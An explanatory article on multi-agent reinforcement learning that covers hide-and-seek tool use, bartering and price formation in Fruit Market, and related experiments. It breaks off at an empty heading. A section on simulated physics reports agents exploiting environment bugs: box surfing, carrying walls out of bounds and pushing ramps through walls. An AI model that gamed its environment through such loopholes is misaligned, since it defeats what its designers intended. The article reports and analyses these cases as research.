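# Trade, taxation and tool use learned by agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

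## What does it mean for learning agents to develop economic behaviour?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer programs at once in a shared simulated world. Each program starts by acting more or less at random, receives a number, called a reward, after every action, and over many repetitions learns to choose actions that bring a higher total. Because the programs share a world, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do. Researchers have used this method to train programs for games such as Go and StarCraft. In a series of experiments since 2019, they have also studied whether economic behaviour such as barter, division of labour or tax avoidance can arise among programs that nobody taught to do it. They call such behaviour emergent when the rules of the simulated world do not prescribe it and no reward is given specifically for it.

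Four simulated worlds recur in this literature. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019), two teams play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses Gather-Trade-Build, an economy of wood, stone and houses with an income tax. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) uses Fruit Market, where agents grow and barter apples and bananas. In the Trading Game, from *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), agents forage by day and gather round a campfire at night. All four papers report that agents learned some behaviour, and the significance of each result depends on how much of that behaviour the designers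 had already built in.

### Two agents with something to exchange

Suppose agent A holds an apple and agent B holds a banana. With the reward values from Fruit Market, A earns 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana, and B's values are reversed. Each agent earns 1 point if it eats the fruit it holds, but 8 if they swap first.

An agent is a learning program with its own goal. Its reward is the number of points it receives at each step, which it learns to maximise over time. Its policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into a choice of action, usually by giving every available action a probability. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists "agent", "policy" and "model" among the terms that economists and reinforcement-learning researchers use differently. The two senses of "policy" are easy to confuse when a simulated government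 uses a policy in the technical sense to set tax policy in the ordinary sense.

A and B play through their world many times, and each play-through is an episode. A training run is one complete training from scratch and can include millions of episodes. It starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the computer's "random" choices, including the initial settings of each agent's neural network. The same code can produce different behaviour with a different seed. Rawat warns that these algorithms are sensitive to initialisation and can settle on poor policies without any outward sign, so a behaviour that appears in a single training run counts as one observation, however many episodes the run contained.

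Johanson and colleagues retell the story of A and B as an economics textbook would, with two farmers, to show what the textbook assumes. Farmer Alice has corn and would like chickens, while farmer Bob has chickens and would like corn. The usual analysis starts with supply and demand curves. It assumes Alice knows that she would be better off with chickens, that Bob has some, that he would like corn, and that some sequence of actions would bring about the swap. It also assumes Bob knows all this. Agents A and B start out knowing none of it. They don't know what their observations mean, what their actions do, or that the other agent is a learner rather than a moving part of the environment.

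### The Markov game

The standard formal description of such a situation is the Markov game. The world is in some state. All agents act, the state changes in a way that depends on everyone's actions and perhaps on chance, and each agent receives its own reward. Then the cycle repeats. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 as the "stochastic game", and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the two names as equivalent. In symbols, following the textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a Markov game consists of:

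- a set of agents $I = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a set of states $S$, with a probability distribution $\mu$ over the starting state;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$; the choices of all agents together form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$.

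The name "Markov" records an assumption: given the current state and joint action, the earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. Agent $i$ looks for a policy $\pi_i$ that maximises its expected discounted return,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i^t\Big],$$

where $r_i^t$ is its reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zheng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.998, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 82 per cent of its weight.

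Since every agent has its own reward function, the definition allows agents' interests to conflict or align. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so two agents playing one could never both gain from a swap. In a common-reward game all agents receive the same reward. Trade needs a general-sum game, where interests partly overlap. Most of these experiments also restrict what an agent can see. A Fruit Market agent observes a patch of 15 by 15 tiles, mostly ahead of it, and has no access to the other agents' policies or rewards.

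The awkward feature of the model is that the game stays fixed while each agent's own problem does not. From agent $i$'s side, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after its action $a_i$ is an average over whatever the others might do. If policies depend only on the current state, this is

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. The other agents' policies sit inside the formula. When they learn, $T_i$ changes, even though, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes, the underlying world may be perfectly stable. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

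The value of offering to trade depends on how the other agent behaves. In a simplified version of their world with only one decision left, A can eat its apple for 1 point, or offer it for a banana worth 8 points and get nothing if B makes no suitable offer in return. If B makes a suitable offer with probability $q$, A's offer is worth $8q$ points on average, which is better than eating only when $q$ is more than one in eight. Agents in Fruit Market have 28 actions, three of which would complete the deal if B has plenty of bananas. An untrained B choosing uniformly among the 28 would therefore complete it with a probability of about 0.11, so A does slightly better to eat. If B later makes a suitable offer half the time, A's offer is worth 4 points, even though neither A nor the rules have changed.

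*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) concludes that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy doesn't, and that the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning no longer hold. Zheng, Trott and colleagues add in *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of their study, that an agent can easily mistake another agent's experiments for randomness in the world. In their economy, a simulated government also learns, and each change in its tax rates changes the reward a worker gets for the same work.

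### How the agents learn

All four experiments rely on policy-gradient learning. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ represents the policy, with observations going in and action probabilities coming out. After a batch of experience, the training program shifts the weights so that actions with better consequences become more likely:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big].$$

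The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more probable after observation $o_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than a separate estimate had predicted, and it is negative when the outcome was worse. Large updates can ruin a working policy, so practical versions limit them. Two such versions are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and V-MPO, and neither includes anything specific to trade. PPO, used in hide-and-seek, the Trading Game and Gather-Trade-Build, limits how much an update can gain by moving an action's probability far from its old value. V-MPO, used by Johanson and colleagues, weights actions by the exponential of their advantage and keeps the new policy statistically close to the old one.

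The experiments differ more in which agents learn from each other's experience. An independent learner has its own network and learns only from its own experience. Fruit Market trains a population of 16 independent learners, meaning that all 16 learn together in one training run. Each episode draws ten of them, and no agent meets a copy of itself. The Trading Game's four agents are also independent. In Gather-Trade-Build, the workers all share one network, but they behave differently because the network receives each worker's own skill, location and possessions as input. Baker and colleagues also shared weights between agents, but found that separate networks went through the same stages of strategy, though they needed more experience to do so.

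Sharing weights makes discovery easier. Johanson and colleagues point out that once two copies of the same policy have stumbled on a trade, every copy can start exploring trade on purpose, whereas independent agents must each discover it for themselves. Sharing also affects what "specialisation" means. Among workers with shared weights, a builder and a wood-gatherer follow the same rule in different circumstances, and no worker can learn an occupation before its competitors do. Independent agents can learn different rules, and one can move into a niche that the others' habits have opened up.

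In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. This suits contests because the opponent is always about as strong as the agent, and hide-and-seek agents are trained this way. Agents in a population of independent learners may not be evenly matched, but each one meets partners whose behaviour differs from its own.

### What the designers supplied

An exchange requires five things: goods, a motive to trade them, an action that transfers them, a way of matching buyers with sellers, and a price. For each, we can ask whether the designers built it into the environment or left it for the agents to learn.

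| World | Goods or objects | Motive | Transfer action | Matching | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather-Trade-Build | Wood, stone, coins | A house pays 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill | 44 bids and asks | Automatic, across the whole map | Agents bid or ask 0 to 10 coins; a fixed rule picks the final price |
| Fruit Market | Apples, bananas | The fruit an agent harvests badly is worth eight times more to it | 18 barter offers | Automatic, within four tiles | Agents name quantities from 1 to 3; a fixed rule settles overlaps |
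| Trading Game | Fruits, greens | Eating both together pays ten times as much as eating one | Drop and pick up | None | None |
| Hide-and-seek | Boxes, ramps | Staying out of sight, or keeping opponents in sight | None (agents grab and lock objects) | None | None |

Gather-Trade-Build supplies the most ready-made economic structure. Its market is a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers post orders at any time and the simulation matches them. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two sellers are asking 3 and 7 coins for a stone when a buyer bids 8. The buyer gets the cheaper stone for 3 coins, because the older order sets the price. The agents had to learn what to ask and bid, but they did not have to find each other, agree on a trade or hand anything over, and they could not cheat. Money was also built in, because agents are rewarded for holding coins.

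Fruit Market has no money, and its agents must carry their fruit to within reach of a partner. An agent makes an offer, such as "one apple for two bananas", which stays on display until the agent changes it, trades, or can no longer honour it. When two neighbours' offers are compatible, the simulation swaps the goods in a single step. If both offers are more generous than necessary, it exchanges the smallest quantities that satisfy both. For example, if one agent offers two apples for one banana and the other offers two bananas for one apple, they trade one for one. The agents have to learn to produce a surplus, keep it uneaten, approach a partner and choose terms.

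In the Trading Game, an agent can only put down half a unit of food or pick up what lies on its square. There is no built-in swap action, so two agents trade by each leaving food for the other, and either can take the other's food without giving any in return. Garbus and Pollack designed it that way because earlier systems had added a special mechanism for each behaviour under study. The environment still favours trade, because darkness carries a heavy penalty everywhere except near the fire, so the agents gather there with little else to do.

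Hide-and-seek is at the end of the scale because it contains no trade. Baker and colleagues gave the agents objects and the ability to move them, and based rewards only on whether the hiders were seen, apart from a penalty for straying too far. The agents had to learn for themselves to use a box as a wall.

A low place on this scale can be a reasonable design choice. Zheng and colleagues wanted an economy on which to test taxes, and a ready-made market was enough for that. The table also leaves out help that comes from the training procedure, such as sharing weights between agents. Gather-Trade-Build penalises agents for their labour, and its designers phased the penalty in gradually because an untrained agent penalised for every clumsy action may learn to do nothing.

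### Autocurriculum and joint exploration

Policy gradients strengthen behaviour that has already occurred, but they do not explain how a new and complicated behaviour occurs for the first time. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the presence of other agents can explain this. In its example, a solitary player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that the player has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which people have been studying for millennia.

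Leibo and colleagues call the general mechanism an autocurriculum, a sequence of new problems that agents create for each other as they adapt. When one agent changes its strategy, the other's current policy becomes more or less valuable relative to the alternatives, and ordinary reward-seeking then leads that agent into situations it has never met. They call this "exploration by exploitation" because the agent need not set out to explore. Non-stationarity complicates the theory of learning, but here it also produces novelty.

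The sequence of problems can repeat without producing new behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy gives way to the one that beats it until the first returns, and the agents relearn the same three strategies indefinitely. Self-play can fall into such a loop when agents forget how to beat older opponents, so successful systems usually also train against a varied set of past versions. Cooperation can also generate a sequence of problems. A group that stops its members from overusing a common resource by punishing offenders then has to settle who takes on the burden of punishing. Leibo and colleagues proposed all this as a hypothesis, and their best examples of open-ended novelty were board games.

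Some behaviour is hard to learn because no agent can discover it alone. In this problem, called joint exploration, two or more agents must try the right actions at the same time before any of them is rewarded. In the Trading Game, each agent has nine actions, and two neighbours swap food by each dropping some, stepping across and picking up what the other left. An agent acting uniformly at random takes its three steps in order once in 729 attempts, and two such agents both do so together once in 531,441. If only half the swap happens, the agent that picks up the food gains, but the one that dropped it loses food and gets nothing in return.

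Much of what the designers built in reduces that number. Two Fruit Market agents acting at random, standing close together with three fruit each, make compatible offers in 36 of the 784 combinations of their actions, or about one in 22, and the chance improves because offers stay on display. In Gather-Trade-Build, an order stays open for up to 50 steps and reaches the whole map, so buyer and seller need not act at the same time. Johanson and colleagues stress a remaining difficulty with goods that agents can eat. An agent soon learns that eating brings reward, eats whatever it has, and has nothing left to offer when a partner comes by.

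Competition is easier to start than trade. A hider that happens to push a box between itself and a seeker can benefit at once, whatever the seeker has learned, whereas the first agent to offer an apple gains nothing until another agent offers a banana.

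## How did hide-and-seek agents learn to use tools?

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, Baker and colleagues tested what skills agents would learn through competition alone, with no direct reward for using boxes and ramps. Over several hundred million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb into them, and each side then learned to defeat the other's methods. Since that work appeared in 2019, researchers have looked for ways to make competition produce more reusable skills, and in 2026 one group returned to the same game with agents built on a pretrained model.

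### The arena and the scoring

Each episode places one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine movable boxes, some of them elongated, and two movable ramps. Randomly generated rooms with fixed walls and doorways divide the space. For the first 96 of the episode's 240 steps (40 per cent), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

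An agent moves by applying a force to itself. It can also grab an object, which binds the object to the agent until the agent lets go, or lock an object in place. Both actions work only on objects close in front of the agent. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so a ramp the hiders have locked stays in place for the rest of the episode unless a hider unlocks it. The agents receive positions and velocities as numbers instead of camera images, and only for things in their line of sight and within a 135-degree cone ahead of them.

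At each step after the preparation phase, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Every seeker receives the opposite reward. If the seekers can see a hider for 36 of the 144 scoring steps and none for the other 108, each hider finishes with 108 − 36 = 72 points and each seeker with −72. A hidden hider still loses points when a seeker sees a teammate, so hiders gain by concealing each other.

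### Six stages of strategy

At first the agents learned to chase and run away. As the seekers got better at chasing, running became a less reliable way to stay hidden. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Even a partial shelter helps the hiders, because if a box blocks the seekers' view for ten steps, they gain ten points instead of losing ten. A second box can raise their score further.

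Chasing the hiders was almost useless once they were in a closed shelter. The seekers now lost a point at nearly every step, so they had much more to gain from getting over a wall. They still needed another 75 million episodes to learn to bring a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in, probably because completing only part of this sequence brings no extra reward. A seeker that drags a ramp most of the way to a wall sees no more hiders than one that leaves it alone. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used ramp climbing in a simpler version of the game to test training methods, and its easy starting positions put the ramp against the wall with the agents already beside it.

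Once seekers could climb, a shelter was no longer enough to protect the hiders. Only 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. They may have learned this quickly because they already knew how to move and lock boxes. Moving and locking the ramps took up part of the preparation phase, which left less time to build the shelter.

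Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. No new strategy appeared for roughly 270 million episodes. After about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began pushing a box up to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. Agents could always climb a locked ramp, because locking only stops it from moving. The hiders responded by locking every box before building, so the seekers had nothing to ride. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019) puts this last change at 458 million episodes.

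The long quiet period shows that such an experiment can be stopped too early. Quanta Magazine reports that the team had suspected the process was finished after ramp defence, and that if they had stopped at 300 million episodes, they would have published four stages instead of six. Baker and colleagues do not expect a seventh stage. They consider the range of strategies in this arena to be bounded and describe the work as a proof of concept.

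The score alone would not have shown any of this. In a zero-sum contest, rewards can stay flat because both teams are improving at the same rate or because neither is learning anything, as OpenAI pointed out in its post about the experiment. The researchers therefore also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. These measures show when agents change what they do with objects, but someone still has to watch the episodes to recognise a shelter.

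### Division of labour among hiders

Hiders on the same team learned to work together, and each often brought its own box to the building site. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Additional hiders helped most in the later stages, when the team had to deal with ramps and loose boxes and still finish a shelter within 96 steps.

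By these figures, each extra hider also adds much less than the one before. For every 100 boxes a lone hider locks, each member of a pair locks about 63 and each member of a trio about 45 over the same number of episodes. Some of that decline may occur because the arena has a limited number of boxes. A higher total is also weak evidence of division of labour in the economist's sense, where people take up different occupations, especially as these hiders shared their network weights.

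The hiders shared a team reward, so a hider that spent the whole preparation phase moving ramps benefited as much as its teammates from the shelter they built. In trade, by contrast, an agent that helps another may get nothing back.

### What the sequence depended on

Reaching ramp defence took 31.7 billion simulated steps and 34 hours of training. At 240 steps an episode, that is about 132 million episodes. The episode counts for the separate stages add up to only 110 million, so they are rough estimates.

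Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the weights, also mattered. The standard batch size was 64,000. Halving it to 32,000 made little difference to the number of episodes needed, although training took more time. Baker and colleagues report that with batches of 16,000 and 8,000, training never converged. OpenAI's post says, slightly more carefully, that these smaller batches did not reach ramp defence within the allotted number of episodes. They might have reached it with more training, since box surfing appeared after a gap of 270 million episodes. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of which actions helped, so a rare success with a ramp could easily be lost in the noise.

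The variety of the arenas had an even clearer effect. In the full game, the number of agents, box shapes, starting positions and wall layout change from one episode to the next. As the researchers removed this variation in steps, the number of stages fell from six to two. In some of the more uniform settings, the hiders used cruder methods, such as running away while holding a box as a shield, plausibly because a memorised routine works every time in a fixed arena and they had less need to learn to build a shelter from whatever was nearby.

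Another ablation tested the input to the value function, which estimates future reward and is used to calculate the advantage during training. Baker and colleagues normally gave the value function the complete state of the arena, including everything behind walls. The policy never had this information, and the value function is not used after training. When they limited the value function to what the agent could see, the agents did not progress beyond ramp use. A hider in its shelter cannot see a seeker dragging a ramp towards it, so the sudden loss of points appears random from the hider's view. A value function that receives the whole arena's state can connect the loss to the unlocked ramp, a connection the hiders must learn to defend themselves.

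Smaller design choices also affected how much experience the agents needed. They needed far more when the arena guaranteed fewer elongated boxes, which are good for closing gaps, or when only the agent that locked an object could unlock it, rather than anyone on its team.

All these variants had two teams with opposed rewards, which created the competition that is supposed to drive the process, yet some produced two stages and others six. Competition kept changing the problem each team faced, but whether the agents solved the next problem depended on how much experience they had, how varied the arenas were, and a training aid that had information about what was behind walls.

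The hiders still learned to use tools when the objective of the game changed. In one variant, they had to protect food from the seekers instead of hiding themselves, and they learned to trap the seekers with the same objects they had used for shelter in the original game. The agents trained separately for each game, so this is evidence that competition can lead to tool use in different games, not that an agent can carry its knowledge of boxes from one game to the next.

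### Exploiting the simulated physics

Box surfing would not work in the real world. A person standing on a crate cannot move it by pulling on it, because the pull on the crate and the reaction on the person cancel out. The person would have to push against the ground. In the simulator, an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the floor. If it grabs the box beneath its feet while doing this, the box moves with it.

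The designers had not noticed that their rules allowed this, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team was surprised. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems. It classes this one as a case of agents pursuing the intended goal through a weakness in the environment, and distinguishes such cases from those in which the reward is badly specified. The reward in hide-and-seek correctly specified the designers' goal of finding the hiders, and the weakness was in the physics.

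The designers had found other exploits earlier and changed the game in response. In the first versions, the play area had no boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The designers fenced in the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. Later, some hiders learned to force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at a certain angle. Dharna and colleagues conclude that building an environment usually requires repeated repairs, because agents are limited only by the constraints that someone has implemented.

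The learning algorithm treats surfing on a box and climbing a ramp as the same kind of success, because both use the simulator's physics to raise the reward. People call climbing tool use and surfing an exploit because only the ramp behaves as it would outside the simulation. This distinction affects how to count the stages. Surfing and the defence against it are the last two of the six, and both depend on the quirk in how agents move. With more realistic movement, the sequence might well have stopped at ramp defence, as the designers had predicted. *SRL* describes an independent reimplementation whose list of stages ends there.

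### Did the agents understand tools?

Baker and colleagues tried in two ways to find out what the agents had gained from competition besides a high score at hide-and-seek. They first compared competition with intrinsic motivation, a family of methods that reward an agent for exploring, with no opponent and no outside goal. In the simplest form, a program counts how often the agent has been in each state and rewards it for reaching states it has rarely visited.

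How much the agents moved boxes depended on which details the program counted as part of a state. When a state consisted only of the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents moved boxes a great deal, since that was the only way to reach a new state. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and speed, or used everything that hide-and-seek agents observe, the agents moved much less and the boxes hardly moved at all. With so many details included, an agent can keep reaching new states by making small movements on the spot. A more advanced method, random network distillation, did only slightly better with the full set of observations. According to OpenAI's post, even when the boxes did move, the movement was undirected and produced nothing resembling a shelter.

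The comparison supports the limited claim that competition, unlike exploration by counting, did not require the designers to specify in advance that box positions were the interesting thing to vary. The evidence consists of distances moved and what observers could recognise on screen, neither of which measures understanding. The hide-and-seek designers had also made objects important by filling the arena with boxes and ramps that could block or restore a line of sight.

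In the second attempt, the researchers further trained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tests that used the same body and the same kinds of object. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents first trained using count-based exploration.

| Test | Task | Result of prior hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes go behind a wall, then report how many went left and how many right | Slightly worse than prior exploration training |
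| Lock and return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Better than both alternatives |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

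Hide-and-seek training helped on three of the five tests, and the gains were small. The most informative result is the failure on shelter construction. The agents had built shelters around themselves in millions of episodes, but when they had to enclose a cylinder instead, they learned no faster than agents with no experience with boxes. If they had understood a wall of boxes as a way to enclose something, they should have learned faster.

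Baker and colleagues blame what they call entangled skill representations. The network had no separate component for building a wall that later training could apply to a new purpose, because the skill was mixed up with the rest of playing hide-and-seek, such as knowing where seekers were likely to come from. They suggest that the three successes came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving the arena, while the two other tests would have required it to reuse skills. Their tests of agents from successive stages of training fit this account. Agents from later stages did better on the navigation tests, which depend on memory, but performance on the two building tests was unrelated to stage.

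Outside researchers disagreed about the importance of the result. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of people and higher animals to handle unfamiliar situations. Judging by the transfer tests, the hide-and-seek agents were fitted to one niche. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the company Nnaisense did not consider the method groundbreaking after the successes in Dota and StarCraft. Igor Mordatch, one of the experimenters, said that the agents' behaviour looked humanlike but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised as it is in humans.

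### Work on competition and tools since 2019

If entangled skills are the obstacle, one remedy is to keep them separate from the start. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) split each agent into two policies. The upper policy observes the game and picks one of five or six numbered skills every ten steps. The lower policy converts that number into body movements without observing the opponent. It is rewarded for winning and receives extra reward when a separate network can identify the active skill from the body's motion, which encourages the skills to differ.

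Rho and colleagues trained their agents by self-play in games such as sumo wrestling between four-legged robots and boxing between humanoids. They then removed the upper policy and assigned each skill number to a keyboard key. People used the keys to steer an agent through a maze and to push a cube, two tasks it had never trained on, and the agent needed no further training. Competition can therefore produce skills that work outside the original game, if the design separates them. But a person chose which skill to use and when, a decision the hide-and-seek agents had to make for themselves in the transfer tests.

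Competitive training has also carried over from simulation to physical machines. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of simulated drones to race. They rewarded the drones mainly for passing gates, with a larger reward for the drone in the lead, and for finishing a lap first. They gave no reward for overtaking or blocking, but the drones learned both. In simulated races against policies trained in three other ways, the competitively trained policies won 91 per cent of the time on average. To isolate the effect of competition, the researchers also used the same reward with only one drone on the track. On the harder course with obstacles, that drone did not complete any three-lap runs in fifty attempts.

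On real drones, the competitive policy's average speed differed from its speed in simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained alone to make steady progress towards the next gate. The researchers ran only three real races for each pairing. Against an opponent that flew erratically and lost to all the others, the competitive policy drew all three races and crashed twice when it had a clear lead. It had learned to race against the opponents it met in training. The drones had no objects to pick up, so the study is about physical skill in general, not tool use.

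Competition does not always lead to more complex behaviour. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) placed four agents in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, where they earned a point for each of 22 achievements, such as placing a crafting table or making a pickaxe. The agents completed fewer achievements when the researchers added a reward for attacking other agents and a penalty for being attacked. These agents could gain on each other by attacking, without learning anything about tools, whereas hide-and-seek agents had to find a new use for an object to gain on a well-defended opponent.

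In the same world without the reward for attacks, the agents began sharing crafting tables, which was unplanned. Agents used their own tables less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among four agents' tables. Building a second table uses up wood and earns no reward, so an agent does better to use one that another agent has left behind. Toolmaking was not emergent in this experiment, because the agents were rewarded for it directly, but the sharing was emergent and required no agreement between them.

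*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, is the most direct return to hide-and-seek. Its agents run on a pretrained foundation model, a general-purpose system already trained on a very large amount of text and images. One hider arranges the scene, and then one seeker takes over. Each sees the arena only through generated first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, the hider and seeker each review what went wrong and add notes to a written playbook, which the agents in the next round read before they play. The playbooks were empty at the start.

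Hiders were building shelters with panels by the fourth round, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by the tenth. Each round had five games, so shelter building took at most 20 games and ramp use at most 50, compared with about 25 million and 100 million for the 2019 agents. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. This kind of correction within a single game is closer to what Toussaint had asked for than anything reported in 2019.

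*AgentGarten* cautions against treating the ratio between the two sets of numbers as a measure of relative efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to discover that objects can block a view, whereas the new agents started with general knowledge of ramps, walls and hiding and had to learn to apply it through a camera and a programming interface. Their training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment, which was widely reported. The results also come from one recorded run. They show that a system with general knowledge of tools can put it to use within a few dozen games. The 2019 transfer tests left open how agents could acquire such knowledge from competition alone, in a form they can apply elsewhere.

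## How do agents learn to barter and set prices?

In Fruit Market, an environment built by Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind, two agents that find each other can both gain, whereas hide-and-seek was zero-sum. Agents that began by acting at random learned to swap apples for bananas. The exchange rate depended on which fruit was scarcer, as economic theory predicts, but the amount of fruit they grew at each price matched the theory much less well.

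### Why trade pays at any price

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and puts five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers on a map crossed by rings of water. Apple trees grow on about 15 per cent of the open tiles and banana trees on another 15 per cent, in new places each episode. To harvest, an agent stands on a ripe tree. At each step, an Apple Farmer has a 100 per cent chance of picking from an apple tree and a 5 per cent chance from a banana tree. For a Banana Farmer, these chances are reversed. A successful harvest yields two fruit, and the tree then takes 50 steps to bear again. An agent loses 0.25 points for each tile it walks and another point for each step in water. Agents that go 30 steps without eating also lose points, and this penalty proved important for getting trade started.

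An Apple Farmer earns 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. One step on a ripe apple tree gives it two apples. It can eat them for 2 points, or swap them for two bananas and eat those for 16. It could also pick the bananas itself, but each step on a banana tree has only a one in twenty chance of yielding them, so this takes about 20 steps on average.

The 18 possible offers cover every combination of one to three apples against one to three bananas, in both directions. Both farmers gain at every available rate compared with eating the fruit they pick easily, but the split of the gain varies widely with the rate. The worst terms for an Apple Farmer are three apples for one banana, where it gives up apples worth 3 points to it for a banana worth 8. Its partner gives up a banana worth 1 point and receives apples worth 24. At the other extreme, a Banana Farmer gives three bananas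 worth 3 points to it for one apple worth 8.

### How the simulation matches offers

The rule that pairs buyers with sellers strongly influences how prices can change. At the end of each step, the simulation goes through the agents in random order. For each one, it lists the agents within four tiles that are making compatible offers and removes any whose terms are worse than another's on the list. It then applies the same test from the other side, so that both partners get the best terms within reach. If more than one possible partner remains, it picks the nearest, choosing at random if there is a tie.

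Suppose an Apple Farmer asks for one banana in exchange for one apple. Of two Banana Farmers nearby, one offers one banana for an apple and the other offers two. The farmer offering two gets the apple but gives only one banana, because that is all the Apple Farmer asked for.

A generous offer therefore moves an agent to the front of the queue, and the agent gives up nothing extra until agents on the other side learn to ask for more. This lets one agent try new terms while the others keep to the old ones. If the two offers had to match exactly, an agent that raised its offer could not trade on the new terms until a partner noticed and changed its own. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that their rule builds some economic knowledge into the world, since it gives priority to better offers before any agent has learned to prefer them.

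### From the first swaps to a stable price

Eight of the 16 agents are Apple Farmers and eight are Banana Farmers, and their roles never change. The agents trained for an average of 800 million steps, or 800,000 episodes, each. This took about 1.3 million episodes in total because each agent sits out some of them.

At first, agents of both kinds ate some of the fruit they were good at picking. They soon switched to eating almost only the other fruit, while still picking their own. Apple Farmers, for example, picked apples but ate bananas, so the agents must have been exchanging fruit.

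With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, the most common exchange changed several times during the first tenth of training. It began as one apple for one banana, then became two for two, then three apples for two bananas, and finally three for three. The price of an apple in bananas started at 1, dipped towards 0.67 and returned to 1. Trading three for three keeps the same price as one for one but moves three times as much fruit per offer. The population settled at about 250 exchanges per episode. At three apples per exchange, that is about 750 of the roughly 800 apples the agents grew.

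Johanson and colleagues then trained a new population in a world with twice as many apple trees. These agents quickly settled on three apples for two bananas, a price of 0.67 bananas per apple. The extra apples mainly benefited the Banana Farmers, who like to eat apples and earned just under 2,000 points per episode from them. The Apple Farmers earned just over 1,000 from bananas.

The rewards did not force either price. Both sides gain at any price from three apples for one banana to one apple for three bananas, so a population with twice as many apple trees could have stayed at one for one, or even settled on a price that made apples expensive. The most natural reading is that competition among agents of the same kind pushes the price of apples down. When apples are plentiful, several Apple Farmers may be offering them to the same Banana Farmer, and the one that offers three apples for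 two bananas trades before the one that offers two for two.

Garbus and Pollack describe the bartering as close to haggling, in which agents first broadcast the offer that suits them best, then lower their demands until they agree. The graphs from the original experiment plot how often agents made each offer per episode during training. They show changes across the whole population, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when two particular agents meet.

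When agents could have settled on any of several prices, the one they use is partly a convention, and it may fail with strangers. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes a version of Fruit Market in a public set of tests for this kind of problem. In one test, eight Apple Farmers trained in one population meet eight Banana Farmers from another, whom they have never traded with. To do well, the Apple Farmers must find a price that the Banana Farmers will accept.

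### Supply and demand curves

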